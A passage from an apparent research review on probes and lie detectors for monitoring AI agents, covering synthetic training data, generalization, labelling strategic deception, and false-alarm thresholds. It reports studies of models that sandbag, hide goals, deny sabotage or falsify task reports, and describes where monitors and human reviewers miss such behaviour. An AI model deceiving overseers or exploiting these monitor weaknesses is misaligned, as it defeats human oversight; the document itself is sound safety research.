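Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied this systematically with probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm somebody, and whether a reply follows the user's instructions. Four language models generated the training data, in sets of 10 to 590 examples. Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC, A, that a probe reached with n examples:

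A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ)

The curve rises from L to U, and k controls how steeply. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples at which the probe has made half of its eventual improvement. The median m was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following.

When Checkervarty trained and tested a probe on a single kind of instruction-following case, such as unjustified refusals, the half-gain size was about 11 examples, compared with 7 for the other two concepts. The concepts differ more in how much training on one kind of case helps a probe detect the others. For high-stakes situations, a mixed training set needed about as many examples as a set containing only the kind being tested. For harmful replies it needed about twice as many, and for instruction-following about five times as many.

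Developers can estimate this multiplier, R, before they deploy anything. They list the K kinds of case they expect, generate some examples of each, train a probe on one kind and measure its AUROC on the others, which gives T. Then

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

T measures how well a probe trained on one kind of defection detects the other kinds, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect detection. R is the factor by which mixing K kinds multiplies the number of examples needed to reach half the gain from training. It ranges from 1 when T is 1 to K when T is 0.5. Suppose there are 10 kinds of defection, and each kind alone needs 10 examples to reach half its gain. The mixed set then needs about 19 examples if T is 0.95 (R = 1.9) and about 82 if T is 0.6 (R = 8.2). This estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets when the examples were real, and for 8 of 13 when a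 language model had generated them.

Generating more examples doesn't make up for poor quality. Probes trained on real examples of the right kind reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on every test set, while those trained on generated examples of the same kind levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. The description given to the generating model also matters. When it contained only a definition of instruction-following and one example, even 590 generated examples gave an average AUROC of 0.71. Adding a paragraph about the kinds of case to expect raised this by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four generating models.

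None of the three concepts involves an AI working against its operators, so it is unclear how well one kind of defection would substitute for another. There is some reason to expect poor coverage, because Checkervarty compares instruction-following to behaviours that depend more on the intent behind a response than on its surface form, and defection is surely one of those. The estimate of R also includes only the kinds of case on the developers' list.

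Probes can fail on ordinary kinds of input that are missing from their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Those trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were still improving at about 153,000 examples, although each increase only added more cases from the same 28 families. The apparent conflict with Checkervarty's results may come from differences between the experiments. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on long transcripts of agents at work, which few of the training examples resembled, and some of their probes were much larger than Checkervarty's and so had more parameters to fit. Adding more examples may still help when developers have few that resemble the test data.

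### Combining normal data with bad examples

Lau and colleagues' formula also allows for a hybrid, in which a detector learns from abundant normal data and a few bad examples. The stand-in for future anomalies becomes a mixture:

h₂(x) = s·h₋(x) + (1 − s)·u

Here h₋ is the density of the known bad examples, u is a constant, and s is the share of weight on the known examples. The method is a classifier when s is 1 and an anomaly detector when s is 0. Developers can build a hybrid of the two by training an ordinary classifier with randomly generated points added to the bad examples. The random points teach the classifier to treat regions with little normal data as suspicious.

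To put invented numbers on the blood pressure example, suppose healthy readings average 120 and known sick readings average 160, both with a standard deviation of 10. The random points are spread evenly from 50 to 250, s is 0.5, and each detector flags a reading when h₁/h₂ is below 1.

| Reading | Anomaly detector | Classifier | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.003, flagged | 26 billion, passed | 0.005, flagged |
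| 120 | 8, passed | 3,000, passed | 16, passed |
| 160 | 0.003, flagged | 0.0003, flagged | 0.0006, flagged |

The hybrid catches the low reading that the classifier missed. It also separates the healthy reading from the high one more sharply than the anomaly detector does, because its training included examples of high blood pressure.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on network attacks, medical conditions, manufacturing defects and harmful text. They trained each detector with one known type of anomaly and tested it mainly on types that were not in its training data. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how often alarms are right as the threshold varies. On one unseen type of network attack, a plain classifier scored 0.345, below the 0.431 expected from random guessing, and adding random points raised its score to 0.793. The score on the known type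 of attack fell from 0.609 to 0.486. Across all the datasets, adding random points improved detection of 19 of 24 unseen types and 5 of 7 known ones.

Other evidence favours using whatever examples of bad behaviour exist. Lau and colleagues cite a comparison in which methods that used labels for just 1% of the anomalies outperformed methods that used none. Roger points to older research at Anthropic, where a detector of unusual requests did poorly with normal data alone but improved significantly with a few harmful examples.

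It is less clear that random points would work for activations. In Lau and colleagues' analysis, adding data reduces the worst-case error above the unavoidable minimum more slowly when the number of measurements, d, is larger. Under one simple set of assumptions, and ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving this error takes 2^((d+3)/2) times as much data, which is about 90 times as much for 10 measurements and an impossible amount for 4,096 activations. Real activations are probably much more orderly than the worst case, but randomly scattered points would seldom land near activations a model might produce.

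Developers could instead keep a probe and a distance score separate and combine their results. Feng and colleagues had modest success adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity to their guard model. But how the results are combined matters. Lau and colleagues also tried nine two-step detectors, which first screened out unfamiliar cases and then applied a classifier to the rest, and these consistently did no better than chance.

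A hybrid leaves developers to decide how much novelty to tolerate. A case that resembles none of the bad examples has an h₋ close to zero, so the detector flags it only if

h₁(x) < ρ(1 − s)u

In the blood pressure example, with s at 0.5, the hybrid flags low readings below about 96, which includes roughly one healthy patient in 110. With s at 0.99, it flags low readings only below about 83, or one healthy patient in 7,800, but it misses a sick patient with a reading of 90. For an AI monitor, a high s would let through more unfamiliar but harmless actions, along with any new kind of defection that looks no more unusual than those actions.

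## Whether probes trained on invented cases catch real ones

A probe trained on invented defections may learn to recognise invented text and then miss a real defection that looks different. Besides being bad, the invented examples may have a different author or format from the harmless ones, or come from a model told to misbehave. Training will use any difference that separates the two groups. Test examples made in the same way share that difference, so they won't expose the mistake.

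When Fabien Roger proposed coup probes, he accepted the risk that probes trained on invented cases might miss real ones, and hoped they would learn enough of the general concept anyway. Developers have no collection of real defections to check this against, so researchers have studied stand-ins, mostly lies, and tested whether a detector trained on one kind of lie recognises another.

### Detectors that learn the wrong difference

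*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, tested a detector of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The detector used embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) rather than activations. It caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the evaluation mixed texts from different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model. The detector had learned to recognise the models, and could also tell one model's honest texts from another's.

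Synthetic data makes this mistake easy. In both the training and test sets of Roger's theft experiment, one model wrote the bad answers and the harmless ones came from a public collection. His probe may therefore have achieved perfect recall partly by detecting who wrote the text. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing texts from a single model and checking that a detector can't separate honest texts from one another. A different method, based on how consistent a model is across contexts, caught 67% of their cases at a 5% false-positive rate, so the cases did contain a detectable signal.

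A probe's performance can drop as much when the subject of the text changes as when its author changes. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) tested probes for eight behaviours. Deception probes lost the most AUROC when the test data came from a new domain.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, investigated why this happens in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on two sets of conversations about insider trading and one set of sandbagging. Its AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.71 on insider trading and 0.61 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on the test scenarios scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations contained the information, but the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction in activation space.

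To find a better direction, they broke the activations into principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They then ran a search that used labels from the test scenarios to select a few components. A probe limited to those components, whose weights were still learned only from role-play, scored 0.93 on the harder insider-trading set and 0.83 on sandbagging. The components that an ordinary role-play probe relied on most did not transfer well.

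Developers couldn't run this search, because they would need labelled examples of the defection they want to catch. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the role-play examples at either end of each component and rate how general the contrast was. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.88 on the harder insider-trading set but only 0.66 on sandbagging.

Off-policy text can't be the whole explanation for these failures. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic researchers to collect lies that models had written themselves, in 12 settings. They asked each question neutrally to record what the model believed, then asked it again under pressure. In one setting, they threatened a chess-playing model with shutdown if it played too well. They trained Gemma 3 models to classify whether a transcript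 contained a lie. These are fine-tuned detectors rather than probes, because the training changes the model itself.

Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie it included. On other kinds, the AUROC levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without the training. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help. Detectors seemed to transfer to cases that superficially resembled their training data. A detector trained on one false claim of inability also detected deliberately bad chess, but one trained on factual lies did not detect lies told in role-play.

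A poor match between a probe's training data and the cases it monitors can also produce false alarms. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used a linear probe during training to decide which answers an expensive reviewer should check. They set the threshold to catch a fixed share of the lies. When the probe was trained on a different dataset, the false-positive rate could rise to impractical levels.

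### Lies on instruction and lies without it

Researchers often get examples of lying by telling a model to lie, whereas a defecting model would act without being asked. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B, using scenarios that instructed the model to deceive and scenarios that only gave it an incentive.

A probe trained on the spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.98 on other spontaneous lies and 0.999 on instructed ones. A probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.92 on spontaneous ones. That is a modest loss, but 0.92 was the best result among several choices of where in the text to train and apply the probe. A developer without any spontaneous lies to test on couldn't have known which choice would work best.

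The drop in performance was much larger when the probe also had to distinguish fabrications from omissions. When trained on instructed lies, it correctly identified 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions, compared with 93% and 77% when trained on spontaneous lies. Luikham tested only one model, with scenarios that another model had written.

In *Did you lie?*, a UK AISI study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to lie, starting from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some of these models act on a hidden belief that the user is a woman. They use feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but say they don't know the user's gender when asked. Others underperform on maths questions in English and deny it.

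The researchers compared detectors on these models and on ordinary models given prompts that instructed or pressured them to lie. One probe, trained on statements that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, read the activations during the answer. A second probe read the activations at the model's reply to "did you lie?". A third detector used the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of honest cases that the detector passes, so 0.5 is chance.

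| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance, so the threshold was part of the problem. The researchers had set it to flag 1% of ordinary chats. A better threshold would have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but choosing one would require labelled lies of the new kind.

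Cooney and colleagues also gave the gender belief to untrained models through a prompt. The first and third detectors did badly on this version too, so they had trouble with this type of lie whether it came from training or a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training made the lie harder for it to detect.

A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only cases in which the hidden belief showed up in that reasoning. All the detectors tended to do better on prompted lies from more capable models, in tests of 31 models with up to a trillion parameters. It is unknown whether this also holds for lies that come from training.

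Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that the first kind of probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues rechecked this result and corrected the code that set the threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%.

Even when a probe is right, its users may have no good reason to believe it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a particular cue. A second team had to find those two, and in the first phase it classified only one of the five models correctly.

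The auditors had probes trained on statements by "honest" and "dishonest" characters. The probes gave clearly raised scores to Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, on many tests. But the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Their caution was reasonable, because the probes also responded to harmless habits that the first team had trained into two of the models, and gave no useful signal on the other sandbagger. The auditors had validated the probes by telling models to underperform and checking that the scores rose. This showed that the probes could detect underperformance on instruction, which was not what the auditors were looking for.

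### The shortage of certain labels

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this difficulty affects the whole field. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. To measure how well a detector finds it, researchers need cases that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest, and the paper says that these cases are missing.

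Some apparent deception may be a reflex rather than a strategy. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be responding to the name. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about sleeper agents, the models on which Anthropic tested its defection probes. To distinguish a reflex from a strategy, researchers would have to change what the listener appears to believe and see whether the model adapts.

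In other cases, the model may be writing fiction. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice, then assured the president that the documents were safe. This would count as a lie on MASK, but the model seems to have been writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to send such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

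A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. If Gemini believed the prompt, its answer was honest, but a researcher who compared that answer with what Gemini normally says about itself would label it a lie.

These uncertainties affect any error rate calculated from such cases. Suppose that a share q of the test cases labelled deceptive are strategic deception, and that the detector catches a share r₁ of those and a share r₂ of the rest. Then

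measured recall = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₂

If 5 of 100 cases labelled deceptive are strategic, a detector that misses those 5 and catches the other 95 has a measured recall of 95%. If none are strategic, the measured recall gives no information about r₁, the recall on strategic cases. Researchers don't know q, the share of cases that are strategic. Labelling errors also distort the false-positive rate, because a deceptive case mislabelled as honest counts as a false alarm when the detector flags it.

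Doubtful labels also weaken the evidence against transfer. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 check their labels, about 25% of the labels changed. In one setting, they put a star next to some answers to suggest that those answers were correct, and models that chose a wrong starred answer then justified it without mentioning the star. The models may not have known that the star influenced them, so a detector might be right not to flag these justifications, even though they look like lies about the models' reasoning. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and for most families found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

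Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether detectors trained on simple cases will catch strategic ones, and that developers would want evidence that they do before doing something as costly as pausing a deployment because of a detector's score. They do not claim that the detectors will fail.

### Knowing falsehoods as a narrower target

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the labelling problem because their dataset, FIBS, targets "knowing falsehoods", which are statements the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes. The conversation may contain the truth, for example in a search result. The model may reliably give the true answer when the pressure to lie is removed. Or the model may have done well on training data that it could not have predicted without learning the fact.

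Their training data relies mainly on the first kind of evidence, which makes the labels easy to check. But it trains the detector to find knowing falsehoods, which are statements and may do no harm, when a defection is a harmful act. The monitor therefore questions the agent after each step, so that an agent that has committed sabotage and denies it is telling a knowing falsehood. Smith and colleagues had suggested this kind of interrogation as one possible use for a falsehood detector.

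The probes did well on two sets of tests with AI agents, SHADE-Arena (700 runs) and BashArena (3,140 runs). The agents carried out ordinary tasks, and in some runs they also pursued a hidden side task. Every step from the first action towards the hidden task onwards counted as bad. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning.

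The advantage was larger at a strict threshold. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a leading open model. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold on the same runs they used for the comparison, so detection rates might be lower on new runs. They left some commercial models out of the main comparison because those models refused too many requests.

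These results are strong evidence that a probe trained on off-policy text learns more than the text's style. Other models had written almost all of the training examples, and few of the examples included any reasoning or resembled an agent's long working session. The probes still worked on test agents that chose their own actions. The part of FIBS in which models wrote their own lies also included off-policy examples, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut.

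The researchers then tested the probes on denials that nobody could judge from the text. Eight models had a hidden goal and tended to deny it, and seven came from the UK AISI study. In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At the researchers' threshold, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

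When the researchers compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the model that underperformed at maths.

A much simpler method did about as well. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it favoured "no" over "yes". The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. Asking the question may have mattered more than the large dataset in this test. The dataset and the larger probes could still have helped, since UK AISI's simpler probe also used a follow-up question and reached a median of only 0.75 on a similar group of models.

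### What the narrower target leaves out

Knowing falsehoods are only one kind of deception, which also includes true but misleading answers and silence about the one fact that matters. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but other researchers have been less open about substituting lies for deception in general. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a 2026 study of eight earlier probes, points out that developers often present a probe as a deception detector when its training examples make it a lie detector.

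Follow-up questions can reveal some of these omissions, but only if the monitor asks about the right thing and the agent understands its action in the way the question assumes. If the agent has persuaded itself that deleting the logs was part of its job, it isn't knowingly lying when it says "I did nothing the user hadn't asked for."

What a model believes may also depend on the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with customers on a free plan. When customers asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the false denials given to business customers, at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% of those given to free customers. The researchers suggest that the model's "free-plan" character may believe it has no hidden goal. An auditor who questioned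 the model in that role would get a reassuring score, even though the model would still mislead business customers.

They offer a similar explanation for the maths model, on which the probe did worst. They have evidence that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks. After they put an example of the model's underperformance into the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This makes their explanation plausible, but it also raises the labelling problem again. When a probe doesn't flag a supposed lie, researchers need some other test of belief to tell whether the probe failed or the model believed what it said.

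Smith and colleagues had expected this. They thought falsehoods would be easier to collect than strategic deception, but that reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs would complicate collecting them too. A model may produce a false sentence by reflex, and it isn't clear whether a fictional character's line should count as false.

### Why instructed sabotage is an easier case

The agents that pursued a hidden task in SHADE-Arena and BashArena did so because their instructions told them to. Models rarely deceive people spontaneously, and the researchers needed thousands of runs in which they knew what the agent was trying to do. They therefore gave the hidden task to some agents and not to others, and another language model marked the steps that served it.

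The probes did more than detect the instruction to sabotage. In runs with a hidden task, the steps before the sabotage counted as harmless, even though the agent had already received the instruction. A probe that responded only to the instruction would have flagged those steps too, which would have lowered its AUROC.

The order may still have made the lie easier to detect. An agent that has just read a description of its hidden task has text in its context that clearly contradicts the answer "no". If the agent had devised its own harmful plan, there would be no such text, though the record of its actions might contradict the denial. The probe would then depend more on what the agent believed about its plan. The difference between Llama's instructed and spontaneous lies and the larger drop on UK AISI's trained models are reasons to expect some loss in detection, but nobody has measured how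 large it would be for sabotage.

### How much a monitor has to prove

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support a confident claim about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% chance the model does not believe it has a certain goal. They think current methods are far from this. The weak hope is that a detector could be one useful tool among several, even if it responds to general misbehaviour and not specifically to lying.

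A runtime monitor in a control protocol can be useful without showing that an agent meant to deceive anyone. If it flags an agent that is copying passwords, the operators can stop the agent, and researchers can label the case by what the agent did. This is a good answer to much of Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's argument, because they ask for proof of intention. But even with clear labels, real cases are still scarce, and a harmful act that an agent was instructed to commit is only a stand-in for a defection.

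The strong hope is also hard to test. Researchers must first show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, which is itself a kind of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can already detect. These tests would leave out lies that no current method can detect, so measured recall would be too high.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* recommends that each organisation decide which threats it faces and train a probe for each, rather than rely on a single detector for all deception. On one set of false statements about known facts, matching the probe to the type of deception raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, which is a large gain but still leaves a weak detector.

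More real cases may become available. Smith and colleagues were optimistic about studying agents that take actions, because an action can contradict a model's statements more plainly than another statement can. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe that detected falsification by agents under pressure with an AUROC of 0.979 but missed most cases at strict thresholds. Hollinsworth and colleagues refer to recent incidents in which agents escaped their restricted environments, broke into outside systems and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object.

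Incidents like these could become test cases that no researcher invented. They may be harder to label than a planned experiment, because an investigator has to rule out confusion, ambiguous instructions and learned habits. A small number of them would also give only a rough estimate of a probe's recall. If developers confirmed ten independent defections, a probe that misses a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

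## How many false alarms a monitor can afford

The right threshold for a detector depends on how bad false alarms and misses are and how often each can happen, and both factors change when the detector moves from training to deployment.

### What each error costs

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | How often it comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep a training example | One lost example | Slightly worse training | Once per example |
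| Whether to accept a model | An investigation, perhaps a delayed release | Any harm the model later does | A few times per model |
| Whether to allow an action | A retry, a review or blocked work | The harm from that action | Every action |

Developers who screen 100,000 harmless training examples at a false-positive rate of 1% lose about 1,000 of them, which will seldom matter. If they check ten good models a year with a detector that wrongly rejects 5% of good models, they will hold up one every two years on average. At the same 5% rate, a company whose agents take a million harmless actions a day would get 50,000 false alarms daily.

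How disruptive a false alarm is depends on what happens after it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a language model checks potentially damaging commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a false alarm there leads to a single retry, because the agent learns why its command was blocked and usually finds another way. If every false alarm ended the session, long tasks would become impractical. When a misuse filter makes a chatbot refuse a harmless question, the user gets no answer. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions that an earlier filter frustrated users in this way.

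### The cost rule

Let p be the base rate, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. The monitor observes some evidence x, such as a score. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that the case is bad:

P(bad | x) / P(harmless | x) = (p / (1 − p)) × (P(x | bad) / P(x | harmless))

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often bad cases produce this evidence than harmless ones do. The expected cost of letting the case through is P(bad | x) × C_M, and the expected cost of flagging it is P(harmless | x) × C_F. The operators should therefore flag the case when

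likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_F / C_M)

If one action in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood-ratio threshold for flagging an action is about 20. An action that just reaches this threshold still has 500 to 1 odds of being harmless, so the operators are right to flag many actions that are almost certainly harmless.

The rule assumes that an alarm prevents the harm. If reviewers recognise only half of the bad actions they see, an alarm prevents half as much harm on average, and the threshold should double. The rule also requires a likelihood ratio, which an anomaly detector can't supply because it has no examples of bad actions, so its operators usually have to choose a threshold based on how many alarms they can handle.

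Researchers at Google DeepMind applied a version of this rule to the cyberattack probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose the threshold that minimised

10 × (false-positive rate on ordinary prompts) + (share of attacks missed)

This may look as if they considered a false alarm ten times worse than a miss. But the weights apply to rates, and ordinary prompts far outnumber attacks. The average cost per prompt is

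(1 − p) × C_F × (false-positive rate) + p × C_M × (share of attacks missed)

so the weight of 10 corresponds to the right-hand side of the cost rule. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, it implies that a miss costs about 100 times as much as a false alarm. If one in a million is, a miss costs about 100,000 times as much.

The researchers first used a weight of 50. At that weight, the type of probe they later selected flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts, compared with 0.7% at a weight of 10. But it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 39% of attacks spread over several messages instead of 26%. They decided this was too many misses and changed the weight.

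### One bad action in a million

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and one of them is bad. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will probably catch it but also flag about 10,000 harmless actions, so only about one alarm in 11,000 is correct. If the company's reviewers can check 100 alarms a day, the false-positive rate has to fall to 0.01%, and even then fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct.

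A stricter threshold also lowers recall. If the scores of harmless and bad actions follow bell curves of the same width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.995 catches 90% of bad actions at a 1% false-positive rate but only about 46% at 0.01%. By the cost rule, the stricter threshold is right if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and the looser one is right if it is about 150,000 times as bad.

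If a review costs $20, those misses cost $20,000 and $3 million. A company that expects a miss to cost $3 million should hire more reviewers rather than raise the threshold to fit its current staff. The extra reviews would cost about $200,000 a day and prevent about $1.3 million of expected harm.

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small group of computers that produces a million log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. If a detector caught both intrusions and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms would be real. Recall mattered much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the lower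 false-positive rate reduced the share of real alarms from about 66% to 58%.

When Axelsson compared this target with published tests, all the anomaly detectors had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. The best detectors of known attack patterns came close to the target. The arithmetic applies to any detector, but his evidence on anomaly detectors came from one study of two fairly simple statistical methods, so it is a weak guide to what later methods can do.

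Axelsson also doubted that people would keep responding to alarms. From research on operators in power stations and paper mills, he concluded that most would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence of this loss of attention with AI agents. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

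If a monitor flags 90% of bad actions and its reviewers recognise 13.6% of those, together they stop only about 12% of bad actions. Professional reviewers who see fewer alarms would probably do better than these testers, who worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk. But if each false alarm makes the reviewer a little less attentive to the next alarm, it does harm beyond taking up the reviewer's time.

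A monitor can check millions of agent runs without overwhelming its reviewers with alerts. OpenAI used one on its staff's coding agents for five months, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of runs. That is about seven a day, or at most one in 10,000 runs. Many came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but nobody knows how many incidents both the employees and the monitor missed. It checked actions after they happened, so false alarms took up reviewers' time but didn't delay the agents.

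### How errors add up over a task

If each of n harmless steps has an independent chance α of a false alarm, the share of tasks with at least one is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step flags 18% of harmless 200-step runs. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a rate of about 0.005% per step.

In tests on 10,000 real commands, Claude Code's auto mode had a false-positive rate of 0.4%. At that rate, if errors are independent, 18% of harmless sessions with 50 checked commands would have at least one false alarm. At Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, about 10% of sessions included a blocked command. False alarms alone would produce the same figure if a typical session had 26 checked commands, although Anthropic presents it as evidence that the monitor is useful. Some of the blocks were presumably right, but only a review could show how many.

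False alarms often cluster, because whatever makes one step look suspicious may affect the next step too. If they come in groups of ten within a run, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per step affects about 2% of 200-step runs. However the alarms are grouped, the share of runs affected can't exceed nα, which is 20% here.

More steps can also give the monitor more chances to catch a defection. If a harmful plan takes ten steps and the monitor has a 30% chance of catching each one, it catches the plan 97% of the time, provided its errors are independent. They may not be, since a monitor that misses one step of a plan may miss the others for the same reason. If the harm takes only one step, the other 199 steps add false alarms without adding any chance of detection.

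### AUROC and strict thresholds

A detector can have a high AUROC but poor recall at strict thresholds, because AUROC averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of that range, and rates below 0.01% make up a ten-thousandth.

*AgentDecept* gives an example. This benchmark gives agents everyday jobs in simulated apps and puts them under pressure, such as with a broken tool or an order from someone in authority. One agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file, sent that under the original filename and told the user it had sent a printable label.

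The benchmark's developers trained a probe to detect falsification, meaning an explicit claim contradicted by the record of the agent's actions. They replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979.

| False-positive rate per harmless turn | Falsifying runs caught, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
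| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

At a 1% false alarm rate, which most operators would consider generous, the probe caught only 7 of the 37 falsifying runs. The sample is small, so the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 34%.

The table also counts catches by run but false alarms by turn, and a run had about 16 turns on average. If errors were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would mean flagging about 15% of harmless runs. That is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.979, if the researchers calculated it over whole runs, as their counts suggest. A probe that flagged 15% of harmless runs while catching only 18.9% of the falsifying ones could have an AUROC of at most 0.88. To reach 0.979, the probe must have flagged at most 2.6% of harmless runs at the first threshold and 4.9% at the second. The false alarms therefore probably clustered in a few runs.

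The benchmark's results also suggest that operators can't reuse one model's threshold for another. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived the user in 25% of the runs that the judge could classify, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. With the same costs and these base rates, the cost rule would require a likelihood ratio about 19 times higher for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Deception is presumably rarer in ordinary use, which would raise the threshold for every model.

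### Why N clean samples might hold the rate near 1/N

Mark Xu's claim to Filan that N clean samples hold the false-positive rate near 1/N is easiest to check for a detector that outputs a score. Suppose that its operators set the threshold at the highest score among N clean cases. A new harmless case arrives from the same source. If the N + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, each has the same chance of having the highest score. The new case therefore sets off a false alarm with probability

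1 / (N + 1)

This holds whatever the scores mean and however they are distributed. But the operators must set the threshold with clean cases that they did not use to build the detector. A detector usually gives lower scores to the cases it learned from, so a threshold based on those would be too low.

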